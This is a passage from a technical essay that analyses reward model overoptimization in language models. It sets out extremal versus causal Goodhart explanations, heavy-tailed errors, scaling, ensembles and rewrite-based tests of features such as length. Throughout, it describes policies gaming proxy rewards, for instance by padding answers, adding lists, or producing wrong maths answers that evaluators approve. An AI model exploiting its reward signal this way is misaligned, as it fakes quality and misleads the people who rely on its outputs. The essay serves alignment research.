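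It is reasonable to call any bend in the relation between proxy and gold reward extremal, but then every rise and fall in gold reward under best-of-n is extremal by definition. Observing one therefore cannot be evidence about whether the reward model rewards a spurious feature.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls a failure extremal if more optimization past a threshold makes the true objective worse, and causal if the proxy and the objective share a cause that optimizing the proxy does not change. The first definition describes an outcome and the second a structure, so one failure can meet both. The paper's own examples come close to doing so, since both involve a coding agent that produces empty tests. In the extremal example, the agent writes trivial tests to maximize coverage. In the causal example, it writes passing tests without the development work that usually accompanies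 them.

The extended use of "extremal" also loses the extremal explanation's most useful prediction, which is that the reward model can be trusted on familiar responses. In the length case, adding 50 words to an ordinary answer improves it, as the proxy reward indicates. In the padding case, whether the answer improves depends on which words the writer adds, even if we call the case extremal.

### Both faults at once

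Real reward models need not have only one of the two faults. Manheim and Garrabrant note that their varieties often occur together, and a third case shows how this would look. Averaging the gold rewards of the length and padding cases gives

gold = i − 0.125x².

Suppose information helps, padding adds nothing, and readers tire as the answer gets longer. The average gold reward at length x is still x − 0.25x², so the gold curve is unchanged. But adding 50 words of padding to a 200-word answer now lowers gold reward by 0.125, and adding 50 words of information to a 350-word answer raises it by 0.125. The reward model gives credit for useless padding and also doesn't account for the point at which length becomes a burden.

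Mixing the two cases in any other proportion also leaves the curve unchanged, so even with a perfectly measured curve, researchers could not tell how much of the fall comes from length itself and how much from padding. But padding the 200-word answer changes gold reward by −1 + 1.75s, where s is the share of the length case in the mixture, so in this example researchers could work out s from that single edit if they measured its effect well.

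## What the shape of measured curves shows

Extremal and causal Goodhart can in principle produce the same gold curve, but measured curves might still have features that only one of them predicts. Gao and colleagues summarized their curves with two formulas, which fit well. The evidence that a fall in the gold curve has an extremal cause is much weaker.

### The two formulas

If d is the distance from the initial policy, the gain in average gold reward is

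best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues chose both forms by experimenting with their data, not by deriving them from a theory. The constants α and β differ between reward models.

For best-of-n, α is the slope of the curve at the start, and β determines how quickly the curve bends down. Gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum gold score.) If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, gold reward peaks at a distance of 2 (a KL divergence of 4 nats) and returns to its starting level at a distance of 4 (16 nats).

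α and β mean something different for reinforcement learning. Here α is the gain at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero, rather than the initial slope. The slope is α − β − β log d, which grows without limit as d approaches zero, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula probably fails near the origin for this reason. They also tried forms with a finite slope at the origin. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) made the extrapolations substantially worse. Replacing it with a power of d required an extra constant, and the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was nearly logarithmic.

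Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. That is sixty times as many samples, but the distance increases only from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated from shorter distances to longer ones, but the team chose its form after seeing the full curves, so this was not an advance prediction.

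"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. The proxy reward looks linear in d, but a straight line fits badly because the curve bends slightly at first. The paper interprets the gap between the slope of the proxy reward and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart. That gap is hard to define if the proxy reward has no single slope, and harder still for reinforcement learning, where α is not a slope either.

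The formulas also describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55.

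### From a falling curve to extremal Goodhart

The argument starts from the rule for regressional Goodhart given earlier, which Gao and colleagues state in a more general form. Let X be the gold reward, Z the noise and X + Z the proxy reward. They assume that X is normally distributed, that Z is independent of X, and that Z is either normal or never more than a small amount δ from its mean. Then

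E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) + ε.

The term ε is zero if the noise is normal. If the noise is bounded, ε shrinks faster than Var(Z) as δ goes to zero. The rest of the right-hand side is a line in c with a positive slope, so the expected gold reward always rises with the proxy reward.

Because the measured gold reward falls, Gao and colleagues recognize that either the noise violates these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart is occurring. They attribute both the fall and β mainly to extremal Goodhart. They give no argument that rules out the alternatives, though they find it natural that β shrinks as reward models get larger, since they consider larger models more robust.

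The padding case in the previous section is a counterexample to this assignment. Its gold curve under exponential tilting is 1.414d − 0.5d², and its proxy reward rises by 1.414d. The two slopes are equal at d = 0, so the fault affects only β, even though a spurious feature causes it.

Gold reward can fall even when the noise is independent and bounded, provided the bound is not tight. Suppose the gold reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model is perfect except that it adds 5 points for a stock phrase, which appears in one response in a thousand regardless of quality. If we keep only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds some threshold, their average gold reward is as follows.

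| Minimum proxy reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gold reward | 1.52 | 2.27 | 1.93 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 1.53 |

Only one response in 3.5 million earns 5 points on merit, whereas one in 2,000 contains the phrase and is at least average. Once selection is strict enough, most of the selected responses therefore contain the phrase, and gold reward rises again only when selection starts to favour the good responses among them. The reward model makes the same mistake on every response with the phrase, however ordinary the response is otherwise, so this is causal Goodhart on the broad definition.

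### Noise with a heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail if its extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential distribution, as is the case for financial returns. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a proxy that equals true quality plus an error. They prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting for ever higher proxy values eventually brings average quality back to its starting level.

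*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier forum post by two of the same authors, explains why. With normal distributions, probability drops quickly at the extremes. Fewer than 1% of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are at least 5 above it. A very high score is therefore most likely to come from fairly high quality combined with a fairly large error. With a heavy-tailed error, a single enormous error is more likely than that combination, so the top-scoring responses are ordinary ones whose scores are far too high. Average quality can then rise under mild selection and fall back as selection gets stronger. The post classifies this as regressional Goodhart, so quality can fall without any extremal or causal Goodhart.

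Independent errors cannot push average quality below its starting level. A better response can reach any given score with a lower error, so it is at least as likely to reach that score as a worse response. Selecting for high scores therefore either shifts the mixture toward better responses or leaves it unchanged. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n and exponential tilting, because both favour higher proxy rewards.

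Heavy tails also make it harder to rule out the extremal explanation when a policy goes wrong while staying close to the initial policy. Kwa and colleagues show that when the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence from the initial policy close to zero. Such a policy behaves like the initial policy except that it produces responses with a reward above some huge value t slightly more often, a fraction c/t of the time. This raises the average proxy reward by about c. The KL divergence goes to zero as t grows, because responses that extreme were not very rare under the initial policy.

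In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish weak Goodhart, where further optimization is useless, from strong Goodhart, where it is harmful. They get weak Goodhart when quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with rate λ. Once the required score m is above 1, a response of quality g reaches it with probability e^(−λ(m − g)). Raising m reduces this probability by the same factor for every g, so the mix of qualities among responses that reach m stays the same and the curve is flat.

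They get the strong kind when the error follows a power law. Average quality then rises, falls sharply and ends where it began. Their rule of thumb for that setting is that selecting fewer than the top 14%, which is about as selective as best-of-7, can be counterproductive even if proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99. With a log-normal error, their numerical calculations suggest that average quality rises, falls and rises again, although they warn that the calculations may be unreliable.

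It is not clear that real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with the larger one. The rewards looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the initial policy but would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These tests concern the tail of the reward rather than the error, but a light-tailed reward usually means that the error is light-tailed too.

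### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then quality should keep rising in the long run. They suggest that Gao and colleagues saw quality fall because errors depended on quality. They write that optimization for high error "may activate features in the proxy reward models that are undesirable". This sounds like causal Goodhart, but it also fits features that become undesirable only in extreme amounts. Kwa and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked, had heavy-tailed errors, which would explain the fall without errors depending on quality.

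Dependence alone does not bend the curve. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among cases where the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If the goal varies more than the error does, the coefficient is always positive, so more selection raises the goal. This is called benign Goodhart, because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected cases goes to zero. If the error varies more and is negatively related to the goal, the coefficient can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and selection lowers the goal from the start. The goal doesn't rise and then fall in either case.

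A fall to the minimum requires a different kind of dependence between the error and the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is smallest. The average goal then falls to 0, the worst possible value, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse example, in which the goal has no lower limit and its average goes to minus infinity. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. Only the thickness of its tail changes with the goal, so a developer who checked the reward model for bias and variance would not detect the problem.

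Smaller errors can do damage too. Kwa and colleagues imagine a normally distributed quality V with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy has a normal error with mean zero when V is between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. A very high score then almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large positive error. As the score rises, average quality should approach 1, not 0 as they say, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest error to reach a given score. Either limit supports their point, because quality would rise without limit if the error were equally large for every response. Making the proxy more accurate on excellent responses has therefore made optimization less useful.

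These results are about probability distributions and do not explain why a response gets a large error. A reward model might overrate poor responses because they are unlike its training data, or because they contain a feature it wrongly rewards. Readers of the forum post disagreed about such a case. One imagined an AI system whose research papers people rate partly by their source, which the system cannot control. Any of its papers that still got a high rating would have to be unusual in other ways, so ratings might no longer track quality. The commenter thought this resembled causal Goodhart, and another replied that it was closer to extremal Goodhart.

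### Falls without any noise

Gold reward can also fall when the proxy contains no noise and its error is the same everywhere. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how this happens in decision processes, where an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward for each choice. The paper represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and every reward function corresponds to a fixed direction in that space.

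Optimization moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, then moves it along that face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises until the policy reaches the face. Moving along the face may then lower the true reward.

A policy that chooses among three responses is enough to show the effect. Suppose responses A, B and C have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and gold rewards of 0, 3 and 1. The policy starts by choosing each a third of the time, for an average gold reward of 1.33. The fastest way to raise the average proxy reward is to move probability from A to C, which raises the average gold reward to 1.67 by the time A has no probability left. The only way to raise the proxy reward further is to move probability from B to C, which lowers the average gold reward to 1. The average gold reward therefore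 starts to fall once there is no probability left to move from A, even though each response's rewards stay the same throughout.

Karwowski and colleagues drew random pairs of true and proxy rewards in grid worlds, trees and other small environments. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. A fall was less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward. A language model has vastly more possible responses than these environments have actions, so it would probably run out of bad responses gradually rather than at a sharp corner.

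*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a related mechanism. People care about several attributes, the proxy includes only some of them, and resources are limited. If optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The harm depends on how low those values can go. For example, a hypothetical reward model might count the points an answer makes and ignore how well it explains them. Adding points is harmless while there is space left, but at a word limit each new point displaces some explanation.

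In a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a reader objects that this result is unsurprising because the model assumes that improving one attribute always worsens another. Real policies can often avoid this tradeoff, especially early in training.

Gao and colleagues compare this mechanism to extremal Goodhart and note that its curves look very similar to their own. The comparison seems doubtful because a reward model that ignores explanation does so for ordinary answers as well as extreme ones. Deleting the explanation from an ordinary answer would show this.

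### What the end of a curve can exclude

Many mechanisms could therefore make gold reward rise and then fall. Its final level is more informative, at least under best-of-n or exponential tilting.

| Where gold reward ends | Excluded | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising | Faults that outweigh the gains within the measured range | Any fault that is harmless or does its damage later |
| Level | Normal gold reward with independent normal noise | Limited quality with exponential noise; length that stops helping; harmless padding |
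| Back at the start | Normal gold reward with independent normal noise | Independent heavy-tailed noise; any harmful fault, if the fall would continue |
| Below the start | All independent noise, whatever its distribution | Harmful extremes; harmful spurious features; omitted qualities |

The curves' endings can rule out some kinds of noise, but none rules out the extremal or the causal explanation. Gold reward can end below its starting level if longer answers get worse beyond 500 words, or if padding makes answers worse at any length. With milder faults, it can level off under either explanation, because extra length may stop helping at some point, or a policy may have included all the relevant information and be adding only harmless padding.

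Curves from reinforcement learning are harder to interpret, because training can lower the average gold reward of responses with a given proxy reward. Gold reward could then fall below its starting level even if the proxy's errors were independent of quality among the initial policy's responses.

A best-of-n curve is also hard to follow to its end. Under the fitted formula, gold reward returns to its starting level at twice the distance of the peak, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak is at 2 nats, this takes about 8,000 samples per prompt, roughly the largest number Aouad and colleagues used in their 2026 experiments. If the peak is at 6 nats, it takes about 70 billion. The formula also implies that gold reward then keeps falling, which Gao and colleagues describe as an unbounded loss. This can't be true of best-of-n with a finite set of possible responses, because the worst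 response has a finite gold reward. The formula is reliable only near the distances they measured.

### The same shape without a separate reward model

If the shape of the curve depended on a particular cause, a very different training method might change it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO) and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. These methods train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, so they don't score new responses.

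The team trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of gold reward, they used each model's win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4. For all three methods, this win rate tended to rise and then fall as the policy moved further from its starting point. Models with weak penalties often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

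The logarithmic formula that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the quadratic in d that they used for best-of-n did about as well, so the success of either formula is weak evidence about what caused the fall. Rafailov and colleagues list versions of both the extremal and the causal explanation as the prevailing accounts of overoptimization in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the fits are not evidence for one over the other.

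The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no fall. But IPO tended to keep policies closer to their starting point under the same penalty, so this model may not have moved far enough for a fall to appear. Even a curve that kept rising at much greater distances would not show that a model had learned the right features. In the earlier shared-cause example, the gold curve never falls, even though the reward model relies entirely on length.

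## Changing the reward model's size, data and random seed

Many different faults can produce the same gold curve, but researchers can also train a series of reward models and see how the curve changes. Using larger models or more comparisons can remove a fault only if the training data contain the information needed to correct it. The data contain that information for some extremal faults and some causal faults, so whether a fault disappears with scaling does not by itself show which kind it is.

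### Which faults scaling should remove

An extremal fault can occur because the reward model has learned an oversimplified relation. In the earlier invented example, an answer of L words has quality 10L − 0.01L², and all the training answers are shorter than 100 words. At 100 words the squared term lowers quality from 1,000 to 900, so a flexible enough model with enough comparisons can detect the bend. Its predictions for longer answers may improve slowly, because small errors grow outside the training range. If the model puts the coefficient of L² at −0.009 instead of −0.01, its prediction is off by 10 at 100 words and by 1,000 at 1,000 words.

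An extremal fault can also come from a regime missing from the training data. A larger reward model does not reliably fix this, because no comparison penalizes the wrong prediction, although a larger pretrained model may guess better. More data from the same source help only if the regime is rare in that source rather than absent. If one response in 10,000 is a repetition loop, 600 comparisons will probably include none, while 300,000 will include about 60. If the policy reaches a regime only through reinforcement learning, developers need new data from the optimized policy.

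For a causal fault, it matters whether the reward model can read the true cause of quality from the text. In the earlier shared-cause example, informativeness has a variance of 1, and length and quality each equal informativeness plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Suppose the reward model can also estimate informativeness from the text, with an independent error of variance v. Its best prediction of quality then awards

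1/(2 + 1/v)

points per unit of length. A model that can't read informativeness at all awards 0.5. With v = 1 the credit falls to 0.33, and with v = 0.1 to 0.08. The correlation between length and quality is as strong as ever in the data, but length adds little once the model can measure informativeness directly. More capacity and more comparisons should therefore reduce this kind of spurious credit.

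These changes do not help if the cause is hidden. In the earlier example of medical prompts, the preference for long answers came from who did the labelling, which the text does not reveal, so a larger model trained on the same kind of data would learn the same preference. The changes also do not help if the feature always varies with its cause. If length equals informativeness in every training answer, any two weights on length and informativeness that add up to 1 give the same predictions, and developers would have to alter some answers deliberately to separate the two.

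Scaling should help both when the reward model has learned an oversimplified relation, which is extremal Goodhart, and when it relies on a spurious feature although the true cause is readable, which is causal Goodhart. A curve that improves with scale could therefore have either explanation.

### Larger reward models and the fall in β

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while keeping the amount of data fixed and the policy at 1.2 billion parameters. They left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which had near-chance accuracy and did not follow the trend. For best-of-n, both constants in their formula changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit every size, and β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Here α is the fitted gain at a distance of 1, so small and large proxies did about equally well under light optimization and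 differed mainly under heavier optimization.

They reasonably interpret this fall as growing robustness, but it isn't enough to determine what the larger models learned. The fall would look the same if those models had learned the true cause of quality, as the earlier length and padding cases show.

The reward model in those cases scored only length, x, while gold reward was x − 0.25x² in the length case and information minus padding in the padding case. Suppose a larger reward model corrects half of this error. In the length case, it scores answers as x − 0.125x². In the padding case, it scores only information, without penalizing padding. Information also averages x − 0.125x² at each length, so if padding varies very little among answers of the same length, the two reward models give almost the same scores to the same answers. The gold curves under exponential tilting are then almost identical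 again.

| KL (nats) | Gain in gold reward, small model (both cases) | Gain in gold reward, larger model (both cases) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.46 |

Fitting the formula d(α − βd) to these values leaves α at about 1.4 and lowers β from 0.5 to about 0.44. If padding varied more, the larger model in the padding case would do even better, because it could pick the less padded answers of a given length. In either case, a model that learned the whole truth would produce no fall.

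### What more comparisons do

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, and larger models generally improved faster. But α and β followed a less clean trend with data than with model size.

The team checked whether the small datasets gave too few training steps. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684 with no change in gold reward. One pass through 8,000 comparisons takes the same number of steps as four passes through 2,000, but it brought the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially higher gold reward. This fits the view that the small datasets provided too little information, rather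 than too few training steps.

Aouad and colleagues propose a specific law for the effect of data. They took 1,000 prompts and built 300 comparisons for each, using responses from one fixed policy. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, so their smallest dataset covers only two prompts. For each proxy, they found the n with the highest average gold reward on 128 new prompts.

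This peak closely followed a + b√log M. For the proxy with 0.6 billion parameters and noiseless labels, the fit had an R² of 0.992. A straight line in log M fit almost as well (0.990), and the difference was not statistically significant. Formulas based on √M and M fit much worse (0.803 and 0.571).

The two formulas that fit well, log M and √log M, are hard to tell apart because √log M is nearly a straight line in log M over this range, departing from one by at most about 4% of its total rise. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better, but with noiseless labels the tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies. The diminishing returns are clearer than the exact formula. If √log M is right, doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons would add less than a tenth of the improvement that came from the first 300,000.

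### Why the theory has a peak but no fall

Aouad and colleagues derive their law from a simple selection problem. Each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and suits a given prompt with probability p. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives an average reward. The best that any policy can do is pick the highest of roughly 2pM normal draws. A limit of K nats on the KL divergence imposes a second ceiling, and together they give

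gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

For example, if σ = 1 and p = 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the data ceiling only from 2.3 to 4.2.

To show that a policy can get reasonably close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use the posterior mean as the proxy, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With this proxy, a policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward. Allowing a larger KL divergence never lowers the highest expected proxy reward a policy can reach, so the expected gold reward of the best policy under this proxy never falls either. The theory therefore limits the height of the peak but does not explain the fall after it in measured curves. Aouad and colleagues warn that optimizing much beyond log(pM) nats risks overoptimization, but that risk must come from something outside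 their construction.

True reward can fall only if the reward model departs from the posterior mean. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, a response outside the data gets an average score, whereas a neural network may extrapolate and give it a very high one. A network may also reward length in long answers more than the data justify. The theory can't distinguish these possibilities because it treats responses as separate items with no features such as length. The experiments don't distinguish them either, because they added more data of the same kind, which should help both when the model oversimplifies a relation and when the cause of quality can be read from the response.

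### Reward models that differ only by seed

Researchers can also keep the size and data the same and change the random seed, which sets the starting values of some parameters and the order of the training data. Models trained with different seeds should agree where the data determine the right score, but can differ elsewhere. Errors that vary with the seed therefore suggest that the models are extrapolating beyond what the data determine, while errors that all the models share suggest a feature in the data.

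Both inferences have exceptions. Different models may extrapolate in the same way, for example by continuing a straight line. And if a spurious feature always moves with its cause, the data do not determine how much weight each should get, so different seeds may weight them differently.

| Fault | Effect of a larger model and more data of the same kind | Errors across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified relation (extremal) | Fault shrinks | Mostly shared |
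| Regime missing from the data (extremal) | No reliable improvement | Varied, unless the models extrapolate alike |
| Spurious feature with a readable cause (causal) | Fault shrinks | Mostly shared |
| Spurious feature with a hidden cause (causal) | No improvement | Shared |
| Spurious feature that always moves with its cause (causal) | No improvement | Varied, unless the models favour the same feature |

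The two tests do not distinguish extremal from causal Goodhart, even together. An oversimplified relation gives the same results as a spurious feature with a readable cause, and a missing regime gives the same results as a feature that always moves with its cause.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic seed experiments on overoptimization in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They trained sets of five reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and used a gold model with 7 billion. The models in each set were trained on the same data and differed only in the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. In one set of 44-million-parameter models, the model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence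 that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust, and this result counts against that hypothesis.

Coste and colleagues then combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, they saw no overoptimization with the lowest score or the penalized mean. The plain mean led to overoptimization when they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With PPO, avoiding overoptimization also required a small KL penalty, about a twentieth of what a single reward model needed.

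Taking the lowest of five scores blocks an error only if at least one model does not make it, so the errors that made gold reward fall in these best-of-n runs were mostly not shared by all five models. The models also disagreed more as optimization went on. When PPO optimized their mean score, the variance among the five scores rose about threefold with clean labels and 2.5-fold with noisy ones. This is the best evidence in these experiments for unconstrained extrapolation, although different weights on a spurious feature could also produce it. The fall in gold reward was hard to see under best-of-n without label noise, so the evidence comes largely from reward models trained on many wrong labels.

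Later ensembles share most of the network to save computation, which limits what their agreement can show. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three scoring layers reached a gold reward similar to that of three separate models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers on a single 2-billion-parameter model, with about 2,000 trainable parameters each. Such layers can differ only in how they weight the same internal features. If they all overrate a response, the cause may be the shared network rather than the preference data.

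### Changing the pretraining seed as well

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied the seed used in pretraining, when the language model first learns from general text. They pretrained five models at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times on preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The models in each group of 25 were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

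These largest models disagreed much more about which response was best. When two of them scored the same 64 summaries, they gave the same summary the highest score 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time if they did not. Random picks would match less than 2% of the time.

Part of the apparent improvement in the chosen summaries depended on the seed. The reward model used to choose them scored them 2.21 points above an average summary. The gain was 1.96 points when measured with models that had the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed, and 1.68 with models that had different pretraining. So about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when the summaries were scored with a different pretrained model. The remaining three quarters are not all real improvement, because they include any error that the models share.

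Ensembles of models with different pretraining seeds also worked better. The summaries they picked with best-of-64 beat the initial policy's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for single models. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the comparisons.

The same experiments also compare reward-model sizes, using labels from humans instead of a gold model. This table gives the judge's average score for dialogue policies after reinforcement learning, under a stronger KL penalty (0.05) and a weaker one (0.025). Each ensemble averages five models with different pretraining seeds.

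| Reward model size | Single model, stronger penalty | Single model, weaker penalty | Ensemble, stronger penalty | Ensemble, weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.03 | −0.35 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| 770 million | 1.83 | 1.51 | 2.10 | 2.29 |
| 3 billion | 2.02 | 2.32 | 2.20 | 2.55 |

Weakening the penalty lowered the score for single models of the two smaller sizes and raised it for the largest, in line with the fall in β that Gao and colleagues found. Averaging five small models recovered much of the loss. Much of the small models' error therefore varied from one model to another, which would be unexpected if they had all learned the same oversimplified relation or the same spurious feature.

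### Errors that every model shares

Some errors persisted when the pretraining seed changed. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked several features of the responses during reinforcement learning, using both the ensemble and its individual members.

Reddit summaries roughly doubled in length when the policy optimized the ensemble's score. The preferred summaries in the preference data were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so the reward models could have learned to reward length, which fits the causal explanation. But the policy's summaries also became much longer than those in the data, which fits the extremal explanation.

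Lists are harder to fit to the rule that shared errors come from a feature in the data. The share of dialogue answers containing a list rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. In the preference data it was about 8% for both preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models had no overall correlation between lists and preference to learn. Lists might still correlate with preference on certain kinds of prompt. If they don't, the tendency must come from something else the models share, such as their architecture or the kind of text used in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolate wrongly in the same way once the policy has moved far from the training data, which is an extremal explanation of the shared error.

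Evaluators can share an error without having been trained on the same preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy to solve school mathematics problems by maximizing the average approval of four language models (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral). These were general models giving yes-or-no judgements, not reward models trained on a common set of comparisons. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the average approval kept rising, because the policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved even though the answers were wrong. One evaluator was the policy itself, but the other three were fixed and came from different developers.

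Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a shared error limits an ensemble. If J models have errors of variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

With five models, the variance falls to 0.2σ² if the errors are independent but only to 0.6σ² if the correlation is 0.5. Adding models cannot reduce it below ρσ². *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two language-model judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Judges are not scalar reward models, but this result is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that models still share much of their error when only the last stage of training changes.

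Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among the models can't reveal errors they all share. For example, if every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are exactly the same as if lists really were one point better and no model overrated them. Researchers therefore need a measure of quality from outside the ensemble. Independent noise in that measure looks like an error shared by every model, and a measure trained on the same preferences may share the models' errors and hide them. The second problem seems to have affected Eisenstein and colleagues' results, because a separate language model used as a judge found more overoptimization than the judge trained on the same data.

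## Changing one feature of a response

Reward models trained on the same preferences can share an error, so researchers can't tell what the models are rewarding from how much they disagree or from the gold curve. Researchers can instead edit one feature of a response. They then know what changed between the two versions, and can compare the change in proxy reward with the change in gold reward.

The four edits in the earlier invented example serve as a basis for comparison. All four raise the proxy reward, and the table shows again which explanation predicts that gold reward will fall.

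| | Add 50 words of padding | Add 50 words of information |
|---|---|---|
| To a 200-word answer | Causal only | Neither |
| To a 350-word answer | Both | Extremal only |

Only the top left and bottom right cells distinguish the explanations. A study can fill a cell only if it measures both rewards and separates padding from information. Researchers have mostly measured the proxy reward and assumed the rest.

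### Rewriting an answer twice

Long answers differ from short ones in more than length, for example in how much they explain, so comparing a reward model's average scores for the two doesn't isolate the effect of length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of a single attribute by asking GPT-4o to change only that attribute of a response and then comparing the scores.

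When GPT-4o is asked to change one attribute of a response, it also makes other changes, such as correcting typos. Reber and colleagues therefore have it rewrite the rewritten response to restore the original attribute, and they compare the two rewrites. Because GPT-4o produced both, the effects of its unrequested changes should cancel out.

In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the opening vowel affected a reward model's score. It should have almost no effect. One such review scored −7.6, and GPT-4o's rewrite beginning with a consonant scored −5.6, so a single rewrite suggests that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points. But GPT-4o had also fixed the typos. When it rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. With more typos,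 the estimates from single rewrites and from simple averages moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The cancellation requires that side effects be equally likely in both directions of rewriting, and that they add to the score in the same way whether or not the response has the attribute. These assumptions are plausible for an opening vowel but less so for length, because a rewriter may add examples or repetition to lengthen an answer but has to drop something to shorten it. Reber and colleagues tested length, using a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, and found almost no effect, as they expected. This was a fairly easy test, because most side effects of lengthening would not change a sentiment classifier's score.

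Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models. Simple averages showed much larger effects of length than double rewriting did, and they suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of the simple method. This counts against the most basic causal explanation for these models. If long answers score well mostly because of their other content, length alone adds little to their scores.

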